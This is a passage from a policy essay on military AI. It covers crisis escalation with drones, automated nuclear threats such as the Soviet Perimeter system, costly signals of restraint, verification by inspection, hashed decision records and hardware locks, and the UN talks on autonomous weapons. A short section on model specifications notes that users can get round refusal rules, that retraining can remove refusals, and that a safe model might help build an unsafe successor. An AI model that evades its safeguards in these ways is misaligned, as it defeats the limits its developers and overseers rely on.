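This may make a single shootdown less dangerous without making the whole crisis safer. In RAND's game, China probably attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft because it expected little reaction, and it kept doing so until its opponents lost patience. Drones may also be worse at showing commitment. In some of Lin-Greenberg's games, players could send a B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft. Some chose the B-2 because a crew showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019). Many teams asked for both, and Lin-Greenberg explained that the crewed bomber signalled resolve and the uncrewed one capability. RAND likewise found that crewed systems may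 deter better, though its players did not necessarily see a switch to uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, asked American security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon kills US troops. The experts thought the accident deserved retaliation more when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. An observer who cared only about intentions would be more forgiving when AI was involved, because an incident is weaker evidence of hostility when a machine is accident-prone.

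Just Security, discussing research of this kind, suggests that the retaliation may aim to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. If so, observers judge recklessness as well as intent, and a government that blames its software might convince the other side that it meant no attack and still face reprisals. Restraint would then have a benefit that the border example leaves out, because a state that kept a person in control could at least present an accident as human error, which experts forgive more easily.

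The same study found experts less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Both results come from Americans imagining a crisis. Military Times asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond to losing a drone as Americans do, and the same question applies to these results. There is also less evidence about attacks by drones than about attacks on them. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* asks whether the victim would regard a strike differently if it came from an uncrewed aircraft.

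### Automation as a commitment

A state might want its adversary to believe that people are not in control, although the discussion so far has assumed the opposite. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear strategy, showed why using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

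Nuclear threats have a similar credibility problem. Carrying one out against a state that can retaliate would be suicidal, so the target may reasonably doubt that any leader would do it. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would launch automatically if the enemy crossed a stated line, even though launching would be irrational. The more automatic it was, he argued, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

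He also described a weaker version, the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deliberately lets a crisis become harder to control. The risk of an accident then becomes a means of pressure, because each side can fear nuclear war even if it doesn't believe the other would choose it.

The closest real system to the black box is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. In some accounts it also fired rockets that would transmit the launch order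 to distant commanders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that scholars disagree about how it functioned and whether it was ever fully deployed. It may still exist in some form.

Perimeter was a poor example of Schelling's idea in two respects. A person in the bunker could apparently still refuse to launch. The Soviet government also did not advertise the system, which became widely known in the West only in the 1990s, and a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. A common explanation is that it was meant to calm Soviet leaders. If they were sure that the country would retaliate even after their deaths, they could wait when a warning looked doubtful.

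Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders too little time to respond to an attack. American submarines at sea would probably survive such an attack, but their crews would still need an order. The proposal addresses a real weakness, but more robust communications would also address it without adding a machine that could launch by mistake. The proposal also conflicts with the American policy of leaving nuclear launch decisions to people.

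### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested Schelling's logic on the British public and members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. Vladimir Putin controls the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack.

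Among 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying Russia rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second experiment on about 1,060 people omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to back down. The 117 members of Parliament, by contrast, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, but their support for defying Russia was about nine points lower when the threat was automated.

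The results for the public support Schelling less than they first appear to. A country that backs down escapes the risk that the machine will respond to its attack, but not the risk of an accidental launch. In the first experiment, the perceived chance of a mistaken launch even if NATO stayed out rose by over 13 points. Both risks therefore rose by about the same amount, and the risk that NATO could avoid by backing down did not grow. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could make the target yield, but yielding would reduce that fear only if Russia then switched the system off.

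This can't explain the politicians' answers, because they saw no significant difference in either risk. Schwartz and Horowitz think the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have found it easier to justify a retreat to voters. Johnson makes the related point that if the danger comes from a machine, the crisis is less of a test of wills, and a leader loses less reputation by stepping back.

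The scenario also gave the automated threat an advantage a real one would lack, because everyone read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove that its system was on. Leaders dislike giving up control, so adversaries may doubt that they have done so. A state won't share the system's source code, because the code could reveal a weakness. If claiming to have such a system brings an advantage, states without one also have a reason to claim it.

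### Clear triggers and useful ambiguity

A commitment to respond automatically is most useful when the trigger is unmistakable, the adversary knows about it, and the adversary can easily avoid setting it off. Perimeter's trigger came fairly close to meeting these conditions, since few events other than a nuclear attack would produce both explosions on Soviet soil and silence from Moscow. The trigger in the Estonia scenario is much worse because it relies on early-warning sensors like those that apparently mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983.

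Deep Cuts' *The Politics of Air Incursions* (2025) finds that most encounters between NATO and Russian aircraft come from technical or navigational errors, inexperience, or routine and well-understood shows of resolve. Missiles and drones from the war in Ukraine have recently added to these encounters. A machine that retaliated for every incursion would mostly punish mistakes. In the border example, two-thirds of automatic reprisals would be responses to accidents if the neighbour controlled its machines loosely, and a quarter would be even if it restrained them.

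Ambiguity about whether a machine exists can deter an adversary if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a state would gain 10 units by crossing a line and lose 1,000 in a nuclear strike. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that an automatic launcher is real and would respond, its expected loss is 50, so it should hold back. If the threatened response is instead a drone attack in which it would lose 20, its expected loss is 1, so it should go ahead. A rumour may therefore be enough to deter with nuclear weapons, but not with most conventional ones.

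A state can keep firm control of its forces while leaving adversaries unsure what it will do next, as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan. But uncertainty about whether a government ordered an attack that has already happened doesn't show the victim what to avoid doing, because another attack may come however the victim behaves.

Lonergan points out that deterrence also needs reassurance, because the adversary has to believe it will be safe if it complies. She argues that autonomy may make threats more credible but could destroy this belief if nobody can easily reverse a machine's decisions, or if the adversary is unsure whether anybody can. A government that wants its threats to deter therefore has a reason to keep its machines from firing at an adversary that has complied.

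## Making a promise of restraint believable

Adversaries will feel safe only if they believe a government controls its machines, which is hard to show. Suppose a country requires an officer to approve every attack by its patrol drones. The requirement may be a single setting in the drones' software. A rival can't see that setting from a ship or a satellite, and a technician could change it in a minute when a war starts. CNAS considers this a major obstacle to arms control because nobody can inspect a machine's programming from outside.

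A state can promise to restrain its military AI whether or not it intends to keep the promise. The promise is evidence of the state's intentions only if making or breaking it would do an insincere state more harm than good. Political scientists call such promises costly signals.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly: sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020) added two more in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by classifying signals by when a state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later.

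| Signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Military AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large test range for autonomous weapons |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that an officer will approve every strike |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Years of payments for inspectors and record-keeping |
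| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the money by keeping its word | Secure radio links and control rooms for the approving officers |

A pledge constrains a government because voters, allies and other states can punish it for breaking its word. A law constrains it more. If Congress adopted the legal minimum of human involvement that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, a president who wanted less would have to break the law or get it repealed in public.

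Sunk costs are persuasive only if an insincere state would refuse to pay them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists investment in testing facilities as an example, but any army wants weapons that work, so such investment alone is weak evidence of restraint. A government can stop paying instalment costs, and Quek suggests that they sometimes need a tied-hands commitment to back them up.

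Quek's example of a reducible cost is a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters. It pays for the shelters immediately, but recovers some of the cost if it fights, because the shelters reduce the harm it suffers. A signal of restraint must instead let the state recover the cost by holding back. Control rooms partly do this, because an army that stops asking for approval has wasted most of the money it spent on them.

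Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about an unnamed country that threatened war over a piece of territory. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more credible only at 10, but reducible costs already did so at 2. If the same is true of promises, designing weapons around human approval might add credibility at a fairly low cost. But the participants were judging a threat to fight, and foreign defence ministries may be harder to convince than members of the public.

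### A state that could gain decisive power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these ideas to an extreme case. If the United States seemed likely to develop AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival, they might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask how the US could convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to destroy or subjugate them. They stress that the advantage may never be technically possible, but rivals could fear it anyway.

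In the model, a state is either aggressive or restrained, and its rival can't tell which. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, and dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive state would accept up to 120 because it would also gain the 100 later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a state bear it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

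Tied hands can make a promise believable even if the rival can't tell whether the state is aggressive. If the penalty for breaking the promise is greater than the 100 an aggressive state would gain by breaking it, even that state will keep it. If the penalty is only 60, an aggressive state will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough, and break it for a net gain of 40. A deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks the promise works in much the same way, and it also has to exceed 100.

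Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation could ever harm it that much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments might no longer be able to punish a state that had become so powerful.

Part of the "power shift problem" is that a cost that looks large to a state today may look small once that state is much stronger. For example, a deposit worth 5% of a state's economy would be worth only 0.5% of it if AI made the economy ten times larger.

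They call the other main difficulty the type shift problem. A restrained state may become aggressive because its leaders change, or because the same leaders grow more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if it were dominated and 20 if it fought a preventive war. If the restrained state has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 200*p*, so it will hold back only if *p* is at most 10%. This calculation assumes that a state that becomes aggressive will break its promise, so it applies when the penalty for doing so is too small to deter it.

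The outlook is better if rivals are uncertain, because restraint measures then don't have to convince them completely. Suppose a rival sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the US would then get it first, and a 50% chance that the US would then use it against the rival. The combined probability is 21%, which gives an expected loss of 42, and the rival attacks. If restraint measures reduce the 50% to 20%, the combined probability falls to 8.4% and the expected loss to 16.8, so the rival doesn't attack.

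### Institutions, model specifications and removing the option

Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, so they propose combining several. Some would change American institutions. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. The Pentagon could stop using its most secret category of program, disclosed to only a few members of Congress, for weapons developed with AI. Congress could also require the president to consult it before using force.

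Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. A one-day attack by machines might meet neither condition. Covert action is another gap, because current law sometimes lets a president notify only eight members of Congress.

These reforms would make breaking a promise more politically damaging and give more people a chance to object. They could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that it would soon have some.

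A model specification sets out how a developer wants an AI model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers write respect for other states' sovereignty into their specifications, so that models would decline to help plan an attack on a country's existence. Even if users could get round the rule, publishing it and making it hard to change would be a modest signal of restraint. The rule is a poor guarantee, because further training can remove refusals. To rely on it, a rival would have to know that nobody had retrained the model since the last inspection.

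Under the most ambitious proposal, called a foreclosure guarantee, developers would remove the option altogether by building AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities or could never be induced to use them. A rival that could confirm this would have no reason to fear those abilities. But a model that is good at research in general may still help to invent a decisive weapon, and a safe model may help to build an unsafe successor. Developers could try to make each model pass its limits on to the next, but goals that nobody can change would be dangerous if they turned out to be wrong.

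Patell and Guest also consider placing valuable assets in another country. The US could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the US attacked a rival. They admit this is far outside what American policymakers would accept today.

### What carries over to ordinary military AI

With most military AI, a state has much less to gain from breaking its promise than in Patell and Guest's extreme case. An army that secretly stops requiring approval for drone strikes may gain an advantage in one battle, but its rivals can still retaliate afterwards. Reputation therefore matters more, and a penalty the state could bear may be enough to deter cheating.

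Sunk costs may also become useful again if a sincere state gains more from being believed than an insincere one. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a state that keeps its approval rule, because it avoids years of false alarms, but only 4 to a state that plans to break the rule and expects to be exposed within months. Only the sincere state will then pay a sunk cost of 6, so paying it shows that the state is sincere.

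Changing intentions are as much of a problem as before, because a new defence secretary can reverse a policy on their first day.

Secret cheating is a bigger problem for ordinary military AI because a state that changes a software setting may never be caught, whereas it couldn't hide destroying its rival. To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain. If cheating gains 2 and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed 4. If the chance is 10%, it has to exceed 20. Better verification can therefore make up for weak penalties.

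### Inspection

Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical, but AI inspectors have no instrument that can detect whether a drone waits for an officer's approval. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, without opening the missiles.

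Inspectors could read the drone's code instead, and test that it does not fire without approval. This would prove that the inspected drone required approval that day. It would also expose how the drone recognises targets, which an enemy could use to deceive it. And the owner could load different software after the inspectors left.

Physical changes are easier to find. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly fitted 50 of them with a banned part. Inspectors who open 20 drones at random have a 64% chance of finding at least one altered drone, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. With 60 drones the chance is about 95%. These odds don't apply if the state keeps the altered drones in a warehouse that the inspectors don't know about. Patell and Guest point out that a rival must be confident about the systems it knows of and also confident that there are no secret ones, which might require intrusive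 monitoring of data centres. Such monitoring would help with very large models, but it might miss software for a small drone, which needs far less computing power.

### Records of human decisions

A state could also keep records that it can't secretly change. Each time an officer approves a strike, the system would record the officer's identity, the time, the target and the information on the screen. A computer can reduce each record to a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one letter of the record produces a different hash, and the hash doesn't reveal the record's contents.

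Suppose the army deposits a hash of its records with a neutral country every hour. If a rival later disputes a strike, the army can release the record, and anyone can check it against the hash. A match proves that the record existed before the dispute and that nobody has altered it since. The army can also combine the hashes of many records in a way that lets it reveal the record of one strike and keep the rest secret.

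A match doesn't prove that the record was true when the army made it. A program could approve strikes using an officer's credentials, or an officer could approve fifty strikes an hour without reviewing them. The army could also leave strikes out of the records. Investigators might catch these omissions by comparing the records with known attacks, but they would need to know whose weapon carried out each attack.

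Releasing even one record exposes what the army's sensors could see and how quickly its officers responded. The deposits themselves reveal little if the army makes them at fixed times, even in hours with no strikes.

### Hardware limits

A hardware limit makes a machine physically unable to do something, or at least hard to convert. A drone with no onboard processor capable of recognising vehicles can't choose its own targets. An inspector can confirm that the processor is missing without seeing any code, so the inspection reveals fairly little. But Ukraine's guidance modules cost under $100, and a state could stockpile similar ones and install them when war began.

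Many nuclear weapons have another kind of hardware limit, a lock that prevents anyone from firing them without authorisation. Such locks can be reliable, but they restrain individuals and not the state, which keeps the code. Patell and Guest consider weapons that would restrain the state, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. They also describe "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks.

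The missile only has to determine its own location, whereas an active shield has to detect whether an attack has happened. The shield's owner could unlock it by feeding it false signs of an attack, and an enemy could keep it locked by hiding a real one. Even the missile's simpler lock depends on the owner not tampering with it. A rival would also have to check that the state had no similar weapons without locks.

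General-purpose limits on AI chips are further off. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one proposed design might take several more years to develop.

### Explaining an incident

Verification is easiest to justify after something has gone wrong, when a government has most to gain from openness. In the border example, a rival put the probability of hostility at 75% after an incident involving a neighbour that had made accidents rare. Suppose a peaceful neighbour can produce a convincing record after 80% of its accidents, and a hostile one can fake a record after 10% of its attacks. If the neighbour produces one, the probability of hostility falls to

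(0.12 × 0.1) / (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 27%.

If it doesn't, the probability rises to 93%. A promise to share records therefore creates a danger, because a peaceful state will look guilty if its drone crashes into the sea and the log is lost.

The shared material proves at most what happened in one incident. It may also reveal a flaw that an enemy could exploit before engineers fix it. A dishonest state would release only the parts that support its story, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on what they will share and how soon.

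### Rules for behaviour that others can see

States can avoid some of these problems by promising behaviour that others can observe. CNAS outlines a possible "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous manoeuvres at sea. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces. The states would also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and might set up a hotline for incidents.

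For example, a drone might have to stay 500 metres from foreign ships and never aim a targeting radar at them first. A foreign crew could check this with its own instruments, whether or not an officer was controlling the drone. Such a rule doesn't specify who makes the drone's decisions, but it restricts the acts that the other side would find most alarming.

CNAS also suggests that states could adopt a rule of firing only in response to fire. If every state's machines followed it, none would start a fight. But a single faulty sensor could cause a machine to detect an attack that wasn't happening. The rule would also be hard to keep if the first shot usually destroyed its target. Submarines faced this problem in the First World War. The old rules required them to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to attack, so the rules collapsed.

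India and China offer a more encouraging example. Their agreements did not prevent deadly clashes on their Himalayan border in 2020, but both sides mostly kept to a norm against using firearms, which probably reduced deaths. It surely helped that gunfire is easy for both armies to detect. The US and China have a weaker record. They signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

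CNAS considers two other measures. States could mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals, although a state could easily use false markings. They could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, which would be easier to check, but governments may fear that staying out of disputed waters weakens their territorial claims.

Even smaller steps can begin to build confidence. In an unofficial dialogue, American and Chinese experts drew up parallel glossaries so that each side would know what the other meant, as Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. CNAS discusses another option, in which militaries publish how they test AI but not the results for particular weapons. Publishing test methods might help rivals build more effective weapons as well as safer ones, so a state would have to decide whether a rival's reliable drones worried it more than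 unreliable ones.

### Declarations and summits

The United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on its own in 2023. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) urged Washington to develop it with its allies. Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic were among the states that joined that November. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) calls the declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus, but notes that it is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework.

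The declaration only weakly constrains the states that sign it. It has no inspectors or penalties, and neither China nor Russia was among the early signatories. It also calls for rigorous testing, yet the US has since halved the staff of the Pentagon's testing office. CNAS warned in 2021 that principles that conflict with a state's actions can damage both the state's credibility and the principles.

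Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the two rivals committed to this principle publicly, abandoning it would do some political damage. But the promise included no way to check compliance, and both governments could agree to it without changing anything. CNAS had predicted that states would probably sign such an agreement only if it already matched their practice, and that cheating would therefore do the other side little harm. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might still refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat.

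After Donald Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to a Voice of America report that month. No written statement from the talks included this. Taken literally, the promise would cover far more than nuclear launch, but without a text nobody can say whether a drone that an officer launches and then leaves alone would break it. The spoken promise is therefore a weaker signal than the 2024 statement, though it could become the starting point for a written promise.

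### The Geneva conference

The 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Their expert group finished three years of work in September 2026, producing a definition of the weapons and some basic principles, Burkhalter reported for Swissinfo.

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then proposed negotiations on a treaty, with a draft due by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes signs of broad support for international controls, including a UN resolution that 163 countries backed on 29 October. During the conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

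*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. The draft "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. In the text as of about 2 a.m., states would still "negotiate" the instrument, and it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to decide later whether it would be legally binding.

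This is a small step, though the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The expert group was previously asked to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). It must now write the instrument itself, but the nature is still undecided, and Russia and the United States can each veto a binding version at the end.

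### The case for a treaty and the objections

Supporters of a treaty say that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that select targets. A treaty would also make promises of restraint more believable. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, identifies two main ways such institutions might influence states, by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. A government that ratifies a treaty usually has to persuade its legislature and may have to change its laws and weapons. A later government can still withdraw, but only openly. Members of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, for example, must give six months' notice. A rival would therefore get a warning, which it would not get if the government only had to change a drone's settings.

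The United States favours voluntary norms. Russia argues that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Jurist reports that Russia also raised procedural objections.

Russia's argument about existing law has some merit, but a rival can't tell from the general law how a state's drones will behave or whether an officer must approve their attacks. A treaty could specify both, even if it made no new kind of attack illegal.

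The risk of cheating is a more serious objection. CNAS notes that democracies are often more likely to keep their agreements, because their bureaucracies enforce compliance, so a treaty that nobody can verify might restrain them more than their rivals. This is a good argument against a treaty that relies only on requiring human approval. It is much weaker against limits on where autonomous weapons operate or how they behave near foreign forces, which other states can observe. Cheating also matters less for restraints that a state would want to keep even if its rival did not.

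Opponents can also point out that an agreement may become outdated as technology changes. CNAS notes that governments a century ago foresaw the dangers of poison gas and air attacks, but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons as they later developed. Negotiators could reduce this risk by regulating effects and behaviour instead of particular kinds of software, and by scheduling regular reviews.

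Løvold concludes that states which are serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A group of willing states negotiated the ban on cluster munitions that way, without waiting for consensus. They got a clear text quickly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three could still restrain its members, shape what their companies sell and put pressure on other states. It would do little to reassure American and Chinese commanders about each other's drones. An incidents agreement between the two countries would address that problem more directly, and they could negotiate it without Russia's consent.
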